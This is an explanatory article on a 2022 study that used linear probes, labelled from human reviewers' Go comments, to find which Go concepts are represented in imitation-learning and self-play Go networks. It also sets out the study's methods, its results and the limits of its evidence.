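# Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations: the 2022 study of Go concepts by Tomlin, He and Klein

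## Before 2022: Go terms, Go-playing networks and linear probes

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, studied which human concepts can be found in neural networks that play the board game Go. They took the concepts from human reviewers' comments on recorded games. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from a network's internal activity on a position, whether the reviewer's comment on that position contained a word such as "ko" or "atari". This technique, called linear probing, was already common in research on language models, and a team at DeepMind and Google Brain had recently applied it to chess.

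### The game and its vocabulary

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains that a stone's liberties are the empty points directly beside it, horizontally or vertically. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a string and share their liberties, and players call several nearby strings of one colour a group. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture an opponent's stone or string by occupying its last liberty, and then takes it off the board. Empty space that a player has surrounded is that player's territory. At the end, each player scores one point for every point of territory and one for every stone captured.

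Go players use a large vocabulary, much of it Japanese, and ten of the terms recur in research on Go-playing networks. The British Go Journal's *Glossary Of Go Terms* defines several of them in a line each, but some of the ten would be much easier than others for a programmer to detect.

| Term | Meaning | Can a short rule find it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atari | A stone or string has one liberty left, so the opponent can capture it next turn | Yes: count the liberties |
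| Ko | After the capture of a single stone, the opponent could take the capturing stone straight back and repeat the position; the rules make the opponent play elsewhere first | Yes: compare the board with the previous position |
| Wall | A line of adjacent stones of one colour | Yes, once someone picks a minimum length |
| Eye | Empty space inside one player's group | Mostly: a simple rule misses eyes with dead enemy stones in them |
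| Cut | A move that stops two enemy groups from connecting | Mostly, though players use the word loosely |
| Ladder | A chase across the board in which one player puts a string in atari again and again | In part: a rule can flag moves that start or continue one |
| Pincer | An attack that hems in a stone from both sides, often one that has just approached a corner | In part: the shape is local but has many versions |
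| Joseki | A standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner | Only with a catalogue of sequences |
| Fuseki | The opening phase of the game | Roughly: it has no sharp end |
| Sente | The initiative; also a move that requires a reply | No |

A group's eyes determine whether it lives. A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties unless the move captures something. To capture a group with two separate eyes, the opponent would have to fill both, but the rules forbid filling either one first, so the group is safe for the rest of the game.

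A ladder begins when the attacker puts a string in atari. The defender extends the string, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them to put it in atari again. Chasing from the wrong direction can let the defender escape, as White does in the worked example in Pandanet's *Ladders*, a beginners' lesson. These moves repeat in a zigzag until the string runs out of liberties at the edge of the board or meets another of the defender's stones that lets it escape. A stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide a fight in the near corner. Players can usually foresee the result, so they rarely play out the full zigzag in a real game.

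Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. They defined a wall as a connected row or column of at least four stones of one colour, though a player might well accept three. They did not attempt a rule for sente. Whether a move requires a reply depends on what the opponent would lose by ignoring it, and judging that means reading ahead and weighing the result against every other move on the board. Joseki raise a similar difficulty, since a sequence that is fair in its own corner can be a mistake given the stones elsewhere. Players still learn these words and use them all the time without a definition that a computer could run.

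### Networks that choose moves

A policy network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move. The position passes through a stack of layers, and the numbers each layer computes for that position are the layer's activations. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained policy networks for DeepMind's program AlphaGo in two stages.

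They first trained a 13-layer network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from games on the online KGS Go Server. Training increased the probability that the network gave to the move the human had chosen. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

Imitation trains a network to match human moves rather than to win, so in the second stage the researchers had a copy of the trained network play against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Choosing moves directly from its probabilities, with no lookahead, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a program that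 simulated 100,000 continuations before every move.

The complete AlphaGo combined a policy network, a second network that estimated the winner, and a tree search that examined possible continuations. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5 games to 0, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

The Pachi result shows how much skill the weights hold without any search, but not what form that skill takes. A network might pick the right move in a ladder by computing something close to what a player means by "ladder", or by combining many statistical regularities that no player has named. Because AlphaGo had trained on human games, any human-like concept inside it could have come from that data.

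AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program only the rules and started it from random play. At each move of a self-play game, the search produced better move probabilities than the network alone, and the network was then trained to match those probabilities and predict the winner. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

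AlphaGo Zero's games gave less clear evidence about whether it had learned human concepts. The researchers credited it with understanding ko, sente, fuseki, influence and territory, but it learned ladders, one of the first things human beginners learn, much later in training. It rediscovered joseki that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse, so the team suggested that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might be "qualitatively different" from human play. All of this evidence came from the program's moves, and Tomlin and colleagues pointed out that such work does not examine the internal computations that produce those moves.

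### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple linear classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen network's activations to predict a property of the input. To find out whether some layer of a Go network represents atari, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Collect many positions and label each one: yes if it contains a string in atari, no if it does not.
2. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change.
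3. Run every position through the network and record the activations at one layer. Each position is now a long list of numbers, z.
4. On part of the data, fit a logistic regression. This finds one weight per activation, w, and a constant, b, that bring σ(w·z + b) close to 1 for the yes positions and close to 0 for the others. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
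5. Score the positions that the regression has not seen, and compare the scores with the labels.

Doing the same at every layer shows where in the network the property is easiest to read.

Researchers deliberately keep the probe weak because a powerful classifier could compute atari from any faithful encoding of the board, so its success would not be evidence about the network. Many studies also train a baseline probe on the raw input for the same reason. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Probes on the agent's activations predicted its future moves far better than probes on the raw board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probe, did most of the computation needed for those predictions.

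A common measure for step 5 is ROC AUC: the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two positions with atari the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three positions without it 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six positive–negative pairs. The 0.9 beats all three negatives, while the 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of hits against false alarms as the cut-off for a "yes" varies. The area under that curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.)

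AUC suits rare properties. If one position in fifty has the property, a classifier that always predicts no is right 98% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5 because it ranks no position above another. However, with so few positives, a probe can have a high AUC and still produce more false positives than true positives.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Concept-based interpretability explains a network by finding which human-understandable concepts its activations represent. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, first posted in November 2021, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues applied it to AlphaZero, a chess network that had learned entirely from self-play. They chose AlphaZero because most earlier evidence of human-like concepts came from networks trained on human-made data, which might have been the source of those concepts.

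They define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many of their functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose hand-written evaluation adds up scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They programmed another 116 themselves, including functions for forks, pins and pawn structure. They then used all these functions to label positions from 100,000 human games.

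Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, so the team used sparse probes, in which a penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero so that the probe relies on relatively few activations. For numerical concepts, they measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average. They probed every layer at many points during a million training steps. For each concept, this produced a "what-when-where plot", a grid that shows how well the probe does at each layer and stage of training.

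Stockfish's total score for a position is the most demanding of these concepts because it sums up all the others. Early in training, the probes could hardly predict it. Accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onward r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. For many other concepts, accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, more accurately in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

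Probes for threats did best at an early layer and much worse later on, which suggests that the network computes threats as an intermediate step, then discards them or stores them in a form that linear probes can't read. Among the positions with the largest errors on Stockfish's total score, the team found twelve that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in mid-exchange because its search will play the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The probes could barely predict some concepts, disproportionately those about pawns.

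Before seeing the quantitative results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author, reviewed games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He judged that the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material that the 16,000-step version lacked, and that the next improvement, by 64,000 steps, was mainly in king safety. This roughly matches the order in which the concepts became useful for predicting AlphaZero's own evaluations, with material first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility.

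The probe results are evidence of correlation, as the researchers said themselves. A probe may pick up something that accompanies the concept, and there is no value of r² at which a concept counts as present. Experiments that change one concept and hold the rest fixed are hard to design because chess concepts depend on one another. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, an experimenter cannot move the queen out of danger without putting the king in check.

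Later chess research came closer to showing whether networks use the concepts they represent. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, cites 2024 work by Adam Karvonen, who found that a model trained only on written move sequences represents the board and computes with it, and by Jenner and colleagues, who found learned look-ahead in the chess network Leela. Litman switched off parts of a network that takes a player's rating as an input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 moved the computation behind forks between half a layer and a full layer deeper in the eight-layer network.

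The 2021 study used only concepts that somebody could program. This was easy in chess because engine developers had spent decades turning theory into code. Go had much less code to borrow. Silver and colleagues recalled that the prevailing belief before AlphaGo was that Go was too complex for the kind of position evaluation that had worked in chess. A parallel probing study of the board game Hex also took its labels from rules. In Go, a rule can identify four stones in a row, but nobody had a function that could correctly identify sente or influence, and a probe could not be trained without labels. Human reviewers did use those words when they discussed particular positions, and volunteers on a review service called the Go Teaching Ladder had been writing such comments since 1994.

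## The 2022 study: annotated games, labels and probes

Tomlin, He and Klein turned those volunteers' comments into labels for linear probes. They posted the study online in April 2022 and presented it in May as a short paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in Dublin. Two programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a National Science Foundation fellowship funded the work. The study is about interpretability, and they make no claims about AI risk.

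Others had already collected game commentary. In 2018, Jhamtani and colleagues built a chess dataset of similar size and trained models to write comments on moves. Tomlin and colleagues instead used comments to examine Go networks that took only boards, not text, as input. As far as they knew, nobody had probed a game-playing network with labels drawn from natural language before. They wanted to know which of the reviewers' concepts the networks represent and in which layers, but they did not study whether the networks use those concepts to choose moves.

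### Reviews from the Go Teaching Ladder

Jean-loup Gailly and Bill Hosken founded the Go Teaching Ladder in March 1994. Players sent in game records, and stronger volunteers returned them with comments on particular moves. Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upward. The Ladder aimed for a reviewer about five stones stronger than the player, meaning that a head start of about five stones would give the player an even game against the reviewer. According to the Ladder's guide for members, a review took one to four hours, and the reviewer had 14 days to finish it.

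The guide also recommended sending serious, close games and fights in which players "didn't know what was going on", and discouraged fast games and easy wins. The dataset therefore leans towards confusing positions, many of them the result of amateur mistakes. The comments also reflect what a teacher thought a particular pupil needed to hear. Tomlin and colleagues describe them as high-quality because every reviewer had to outrank the player, but a reviewer could do so without being an expert. The service usually required reviewers to be 15 kyu or stronger, and its guide includes a review by a double-digit kyu player as a model.

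In their last newsletter, *GTL closing down after 22 years* (2016), the administrators recalled a peak of nearly three reviews a day in 2003. Demand then fell, mainly because Go servers added their own review tools, and the service closed in April 2016 with nearly 10,000 reviews. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a month earlier, so almost all the comments were written before strong Go programs could influence how people talked about the game.

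The Ladder's terms of use allowed non-profit organisations to republish collections of reviews in digital form. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 games with English comments, close to the whole archive. They kept the 9,524 games on 19×19 boards, which contain 458,182 comments with a median length of 14 words. That is about 48 comments per game, so most moves have none. They left out variations, which are sequences that a reviewer suggested but nobody played, and paired each remaining comment with its board position.

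### Labels computed from the board

A pattern feature is a yes/no label that a hand-written rule computes from the board. The researchers wrote four such rules and warned that these might not match players' intuitions.

| Pattern | The researchers' rule | Where a player might disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut | A move that stops the opponent from joining two separate groups next turn and has at least two liberties | A player may cut with a stone that the opponent can capture at once, as a sacrifice |
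| Eye | A connected region of empty points with stones of only one colour around it and no enemy stones inside | An eye can contain dead enemy stones, and some regions that fit the rule are "false eyes", which the owner will have to fill to save stones |
| Ladder | A move on the last liberty of one's own string that leaves the string with exactly two liberties, apart from trivial cases at the edge | The attacker may be unable to continue the chase |
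| Wall | Four or more adjacent stones of one colour in a row or column | A wall can be shorter, bend or have gaps |

The ladder rule is the least obvious of the four. Since the full zigzag seldom appears in real games, the researchers looked for the defender's escaping move. Suppose a lone white stone has black stones on three sides. If White extends into open space, the new two-stone string has three liberties, and the move does not count as a ladder. If another black stone is next to the point where White extends, the string has only two liberties, so Black can put it in atari again and the move counts. The rule involves no reading ahead and does not account for stones across the board that could decide the ladder.

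### Labels taken from the comments

A keyword feature is a yes/no label for whether a comment contains a given word. Tomlin and colleagues took a list of Go terms from the website Sensei's Library and kept the 30 that appeared most often in the comments. These include all ten terms defined earlier except "ladder". Others name more abstract ideas, such as "influence", "thickness" (the strength of a group) and "aji" (possibilities left in a position).

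Some of the 30 terms are also everyday English words, and the labels don't separate the two uses because they depend only on spelling. "Me" is a Japanese word for an eye, but an English-speaking reviewer who writes "me" usually means himself or herself. "Up", "down", "point" and "force" have the same problem.

The study's introductory example shows what a label keeps and what it discards. A reviewer criticises a move as "bad shape" and says that a solid defence at c8 would leave Black no weaknesses to exploit and no sente moves. (The game is on a 9×9 board, which the researchers chose for illustration.) In the order in which the paper lists the keywords, the vector begins:

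| territory | point | cut | sente | up | me | moyo | shape | ko |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining 21 entries are 0. The vector does not record that the shape was bad or that the reviewer mentioned sente moves in order to recommend a defence that would prevent them. A comment praising Black's sente and good shape would produce the same 30 numbers.

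Reviewers also discuss things that did not happen, such as a ko that might have arisen if a player had answered differently. And they leave out things that the reviewer and the player can both see. For example, a string may be in atari while the reviewer writes about the other side of the board. Keywords therefore give both false positives and false negatives as labels for what is on the board. A probe trained on them learns to predict when a reviewer will mention atari, which depends partly on whether there is an atari and partly on what the reviewer chooses to teach.

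The researchers accepted this noise so they could cover concepts, such as influence, for which they had no rule. Cuts, eyes and walls have both kinds of label, so we can compare how well a probe detects a wall with how well it predicts that somebody will mention one.

Even the most common Go terms each appear in only about one in thirty comments, or more than 15,000, so ROC AUC is a better metric for them than plain accuracy.

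A probe might also predict words for reasons unrelated to Go concepts. For example, reviewers may write longer comments at certain stages of a game, which would make almost any word somewhat predictable from the board. To check for this, the researchers added 60 control words that are not on their list of Go terms. Thirty are the most frequent words in the dataset, including "the", "is", "white" and "move". The other 30 have about the same spread of frequencies as the keywords and include "looking", "fine", "hope" and "exchange". Without this matched set, a difference between keywords and controls might only reflect how many positive examples each probe learned from.

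The researchers also used a standard list of common English words to divide the controls into function words, such as "the", and content words, such as "stones". Some content words, such as "attacking", "defending", "save" and "threat", describe what is happening on the board, so a probe that has picked up something about Go should predict them to some extent. This makes it harder to show that probes predict the keywords better than the controls.

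### The two agents

The imitation learning agent follows a design from Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). Their largest network had seven convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point of the board, and a final layer that combined the results into a probability for each move. It set a record for predicting players' moves in games from the KGS server, and AlphaGo's imitation network later beat that record. Clark and Storkey estimated their network's strength at 4 to 5 kyu, based on its results against two Go programs.

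Tomlin and colleagues trained their version on 228,000 games, more than two and a half times as many as Clark and Storkey used. They then put it on the Online Go Server, where it played people and programs until its rating settled at 1 kyu, the rank just below 1 dan.

This agent receives the board as seven planes, each a 19×19 grid of zeros and ones. Three planes mark the current player's stones with one liberty, with two, and with three or more. Three do the same for the opponent's stones, and the last marks any point where the ko rule forbids a move. Clark and Storkey left out previous moves because they wanted to know whether a network could learn about Go from the stones alone. A network given the last few moves might simply learn to play near them.

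The input therefore already encodes some of the concepts being probed. Any stone on a one-liberty plane is in atari, so a linear probe could detect atari from the input alone. The ko plane encodes ko restrictions just as directly, though Clark and Storkey found one at only 2.4% of moves in professional games.

For the reinforcement learning agent, the team used the trained network from *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a Facebook reimplementation of AlphaZero with publicly released code and weights. The network started from random weights and learned from about 20 million games against itself, using 2,000 graphics processors for self-play. It has 20 blocks, each a small group of layers, and produces both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win, so its activations serve two tasks, while the imitation agent's serve only move prediction.

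ELF OpenGo's input has 17 planes. AlphaGo Zero also used 17, with eight showing one player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight showing the opponent's, and one indicating whose turn it is. This format doesn't include the number of liberties a stone has, so the network has to work that out. It also has to infer ko from the recent positions.

ELF OpenGo is the much stronger player. Its published self-play rating is above 5,000 on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins, but Tian and colleagues called this kind of rating inflated. It rises whenever a new version beats the previous one, regardless of how the new version would do against older ones, and comparing versions more often raises it further.

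An earlier prototype of ELF beat top professionals 20–0. Tomlin and colleagues' code repository, AndreHe02's *go-probe*, uses weights called "v2", which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) identifies as ELF's final network. Tian and colleagues rate their final model about 150 Elo points above the prototype. Against the professionals, the prototype used a tree search that ran about 80,000 simulations per move, whereas the probes examine a network without search.

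Both agents had trouble with ladders. Tian and colleagues tested their network on 100 ladder positions throughout training and found that it still made mistakes late in training, even with four times the usual amount of search. The imitation agent often misplayed ladders too, though Tomlin and colleagues report this only anecdotally.

The imitation and reinforcement learning networks differ in architecture, input and playing strength as well as training method. If a concept is easier to read from one of them, the study cannot show that the training method is the reason. The comparison is more useful for finding what the networks have in common. If the same words can be predicted from two such different networks, the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of either.

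### Fitting the probes

The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for every feature at every layer of both frozen networks, treating the raw board as layer 0.

Tomlin, He and Klein used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained a probe on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had served once as the test. This takes 900 classifiers per layer for the 90 words and another 40 for the four pattern features.

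For each feature and layer, the team averaged the ten AUC values. A feature's score is the highest of these averages:

score(f) = max over layers ℓ of [AUC₁(f, ℓ) + … + AUC₁₀(f, ℓ)] / 10

Suppose the averages for some word were 0.58 on the raw board and 0.63, 0.70 and 0.67 at the next three layers. The word's score would be 0.70, and its best layer would be layer 2. To see which layers were best across many features, the researchers recorded each feature's best layer in each fold, counted how often each layer appeared, and smoothed the counts into a curve. They drew separate curves for pattern features and keywords.

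A high score alone does not show that a network has computed a concept, because the best score may come from layer 0, which is the input itself. This could happen for atari, given the imitation agent's input planes. A peak at a later layer is better evidence, especially if it is well above the score for the raw board.

Even a layer with random weights mixes neighbouring points together, and some of those mixtures may happen to help a linear probe. The researchers therefore also probed a network with the imitation agent's architecture but random weights. Any advantage the trained network has over this one must come from learning to predict moves.

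## What the probes found, and how far the evidence reaches

Tomlin and colleagues found that probes on both networks could predict Go terms better than chance, though for most terms the margin was modest. The average ROC AUC over the 30 keywords was 0.68 for the imitation learning agent and 0.70 for the reinforcement learning agent. A score of 0.68 means that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one about two times in three. Probes for the four pattern features did much better, averaging 0.96 and 0.98 for the same two agents.

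| Term | Imitation learning agent | Reinforcement learning agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Only the top four terms in the table reach 0.80 in either network. The next highest of the 30 is "base" (a group's starting room for making eyes), at 0.76 and 0.77. The researchers describe a pincer as a relatively simple corner pattern, and they attribute the low scores of words like "up" and "me" to their everyday English meanings.

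### Go terms against ordinary words

The researchers compared the Go terms with the control words using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs of values and tests whether they tend to favor one side. The p-value was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so a difference this consistent would be very unlikely if the two kinds of word were equally predictable. The researchers don't report how they paired 30 keywords with 60 controls, though the 30 controls matched for frequency would be the natural choice.

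Function words such as "the" and content words such as "attacking" had roughly similar scores. This is a little surprising, since words about fighting should depend on the board more than "the" does. The control word "opponents" stood out, with scores of 0.85 and 0.89. In the reinforcement learning agent, "pincer" was the only Go term that scored higher. A caption in the study describes keywords "but not control words" as predictable, which is too strong given this exception.

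Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such control words are predictable because they correlate with particular Go concepts, but don't say which ones. The label "opponents" probably includes "opponent's", since the list of controls has "wasnt" and "youre" without their apostrophes. Reviewers may have used the word in stock phrases about one kind of position. Reading a sample of the comments would show whether they did.

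If a probe can predict "opponents" through a concept that tends to accompany it, a probe may also be predicting a Go term like "pincer" through something that tends to accompany pincers.

### The stage of the game

One candidate is the stage of the game. Fuseki is the opening, and players mostly play joseki and pincers while the corners are still unsettled. Almost every move adds a stone to the board, so a linear probe can estimate the stage just by counting the stones.

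Suppose every mention of a rare word fell in the earliest fifth of the positions. A probe that only counted stones would rank a position with the word above a random position without it about 90% of the time. Its AUC would be 0.90, close to the real score for "pincer", even though the probe had no information about where the stones were.

This is an inference from what the words mean, and the study does not test it. The control words cannot rule it out, because the researchers matched them to the keywords by frequency and not by when they occur in a game. It would not explain all the results, because the keyword averages fall only to 0.66 and 0.68 without "pincer", "joseki" and "fuseki". The stage of the game may also raise the pattern scores, since walls and eyes accumulate as the board fills up.

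Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a check that would suit this problem. They train one probe on a baseline, B, and another on the baseline together with the activations, z. The difference in performance is what the activations add:

gain = performance([B; z]) − performance([B; 0])

The zeros take the place of the activations, so both probes have the same number of inputs. In the Go study, B could be the move number or the number of stones. If the stone count alone gave "pincer" a score of 0.88, the activations would add only 0.03. If it gave 0.65, most of the probe's success would come from something more specific than the stage of the game.

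### The same concept with two kinds of label

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect the labels rather than the agent. "Wall", "eye" and "cut" were labelled both by keyword and by board pattern. With keyword labels, the three average 0.67 in the imitation agent and 0.71 in the reinforcement learning agent. With pattern labels, they must average more than 0.96 and 0.98 respectively, because ladders, the only other pattern feature, had by far the lowest pattern scores.

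A probe can detect four stones in a row almost perfectly, so the network clearly contains information about walls. Yet a probe on the same network scores only 0.70 or 0.74 when predicting whether the reviewer wrote "wall". This comparison supports Tomlin and colleagues' view that most of the gap between patterns and keywords comes from noise in the comments.

Mismatches between the rules and players' usage may also explain some of the gap. The reviewer's choice of what to teach may explain some of it too, since neither training method rewarded a network for predicting that choice.

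The keyword scores for "sente" are 0.63 and 0.66, and there is no pattern score to compare them with. They are close to the keyword scores for "cut", a concept that probes detect very well when a rule supplies the labels. The keyword scores therefore can't show whether the networks represent sente as clearly as cut or hardly at all.

### How much training added

Keywords were more predictable from the trained imitation network than from the randomly initialised one (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). The researchers did not report the size of the difference, and they reported no such comparison for the reinforcement learning agent.

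A small improvement can produce a tiny p-value. If the trained network beat the random one by 0.001 on all 30 keywords, a Wilcoxon test would give the same p-value as if it had won by 0.2 each time. That value, about 10⁻⁹, is the lowest the test can give for 30 pairs. The reported p-value is far lower, so the researchers must have used another test or counted more than 30 comparisons. They may have treated each cross-validation fold as a separate comparison. Because folds share most of their training data, a test that treats them as independent gives p-values that are too small.

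Experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) show why the size of the improvement matters. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. But a statistical test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The Go study had far more data than these experiments, which makes a small difference easier to detect but doesn't make the difference any larger.

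Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), had less success with a random baseline. They probed the neural network in a recent version of the chess engine Stockfish for six concepts and measured how much each concept contributed to its playing strength. The accuracy of linear probes correlated with this contribution at 0.69, but the correlation fell to 0.64 when they subtracted the accuracy of probes on an untrained network. A random baseline may be a poor guide to how much a concept contributes to playing strength, but it is still the natural way to measure how much training changed what a probe can detect.

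Tomlin and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, the other important baseline, but their tables list only each word's best score across all layers. Their layer-by-layer plots for keywords use centred curves, which show where scores rise and fall but not how high they are. Readers therefore cannot compare the raw board's score for "pincer" with 0.91. The scripts in AndreHe02's repository save the score for every fold, layer and feature, so anyone who reran the experiment could get the missing numbers.

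### Early and late layers

In both networks, probes predicted pattern features best from early layers and keywords best from later ones. Probe performance for most keywords peaks in the middle-to-late layers, according to the study's appendix, which is more exact than the "later layers" in its abstract. The performance curves for the reinforcement learning agent are noisier and decline in its final layers.

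The early peaks make sense because the rules for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls mostly depend on stones that are close together, and a few layers that combine neighbouring points can pick up much of what those rules require. Tomlin and colleagues take the later peaks as a sign that keywords correlate with high-level abstractions in the networks. They conclude that this supports the intuition that written comments describe abstract patterns that rules cannot easily capture.

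Relevance could produce the same result. Reviewers tend to write about whatever matters most at that point in the game, and a network's later layers lead directly to its choice of move. A late layer might therefore predict "wall" best, even though a wall is a simple pattern, because that layer also carries information about whether the wall matters now. Conditional probing could help separate the two explanations. If a probe already had the rule's yes/no label for walls and late layers still improved its predictions of the word most, the abstractness of walls could not be the reason.

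Conditioning on the input can also change which layers appear to encode a property. Hewitt and colleagues found that information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. Once they accounted for what the input already provided, the remaining information lasted much deeper into the network. The correction made no difference for sentiment or for the names of people and places. Nobody can tell which case the Go patterns resemble without running the same check on them.

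The last layers of the reinforcement learning agent may still contain the concepts, despite the decline there. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. As training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The network could still rebuild the positions almost perfectly, so the information was there in a form that the linear probe could not read.

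*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts were easiest to detect in a chess network's early layers, with up to 85% accuracy, and harder to detect in deeper ones. This looks like the reverse of the Go result for keywords, though the chess study labeled positions with six fundamental concepts, which are more like the Go study's pattern features than like words from a reviewer's comments.

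### Differences between the agents

Scores for the two agents have a correlation of 0.97, so words that are easy to predict from one network are nearly always easy to predict from the other. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of either network, but they could still depend on the comments, which were the same for both sets of probes. "Up" is hard to predict from any network if reviewers mostly use it as ordinary English, and a word used mainly in the opening is easy to predict from anything that reveals the stage of the game. Scores from the raw board or a random network might show nearly the same ranking of words.

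Rounded to two decimal places, the reinforcement learning agent's scores are higher than the imitation learning agent's on 24 of the 30 terms, equal on four and lower on two. The researchers highlight the differences on "ko", "eye", "atari" and "overplay" (an overly aggressive move), where the reinforcement learning agent scores 0.70 on "overplay" and the imitation learning agent 0.64. They suggest that input format may explain the first three differences and playing strength the fourth, but they confirm neither.

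The direction of the gaps is odd if the input format is responsible, because the imitation agent's input encodes both atari and ko directly, which should make those words easier to read from that agent. ELF OpenGo's record of recent positions may make up for this. A ko fight can last many moves, because each player makes threats elsewhere before retaking the stone. The imitation agent's ko plane marks only the turn on which retaking is illegal, whereas ELF OpenGo's input can show captures from several turns ago.

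That record can also show which stone a player has just placed, information missing from the imitation agent's input. Because reviewers often comment on the latest move, this could help the probes predict many words, especially "overplay", which is a judgement about a single move. The study does not test this explanation either, but comparing probes on the two raw inputs would be a good start.

Playing strength might also help, though a stronger network is not necessarily more human-like. Tian and colleagues found that their network's agreement with professional players' moves levelled off at about 46% early in training, while its strength continued to grow. Their final network is also wider, with 256 filters (small pattern detectors that scan the board) in each layer, compared with 32 to 64 in the convolutional layers of Clark and Storkey's best network. More filters give a probe more activations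 to use.

### Ladders

The probes performed worst on ladders, and did worse on the imitation agent than on ELF OpenGo. Tomlin and colleagues link this to the imitation agent's poor ladder play, and note that AlphaGo's designers had added special ladder features to its input. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and instead memorise particular situations.

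The researchers' rule for labeling ladders ignores the distant stones that can decide a ladder, so a network could represent the label perfectly and still misplay ladders. The probes may have performed poorly for a simpler reason, such as the need to count liberties after a move that hasn't been played yet.

The evidence that probe scores match play also comes from only two networks and an informal impression of one agent's games. ELF OpenGo had the higher average score for both patterns and keywords, so its advantage on ladders may have little to do with how it plays them. A closer test could use the 100 ladder positions that Tian and colleagues collected to check whether a network and its probe make mistakes on the same ones. Tomlin and colleagues suggest using probes to predict behaviour in such situations, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combines probes with behavioural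 tests in the board game Hex.

### Whether the networks use the concepts

Even a perfect score would not show that a network uses a concept to choose its moves. In the Stockfish experiments, Pálsson and Björnsson found almost the same probe accuracy for two advantages: being the only player with a pair of bishops, and being the only player with a pair of knights. Yet removing examples of the bishop advantage from the training data lowered the program's rating by about 22 points, while removing examples of the knight advantage lowered it by 10. Tomlin and colleagues call linear probing "fundamentally a correlational method".

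## From decoding concepts to testing their use, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, the same year as the Go study, Charles Lovering, Jessica Zosa Forde and colleagues at Brown University asked whether a network that plays the board game Hex uses the concepts that probes can find in it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* combines linear probes with behavioural tests, which are positions constructed so that a player must apply a concept to choose the right move.

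### Probes and behavioural tests in Hex

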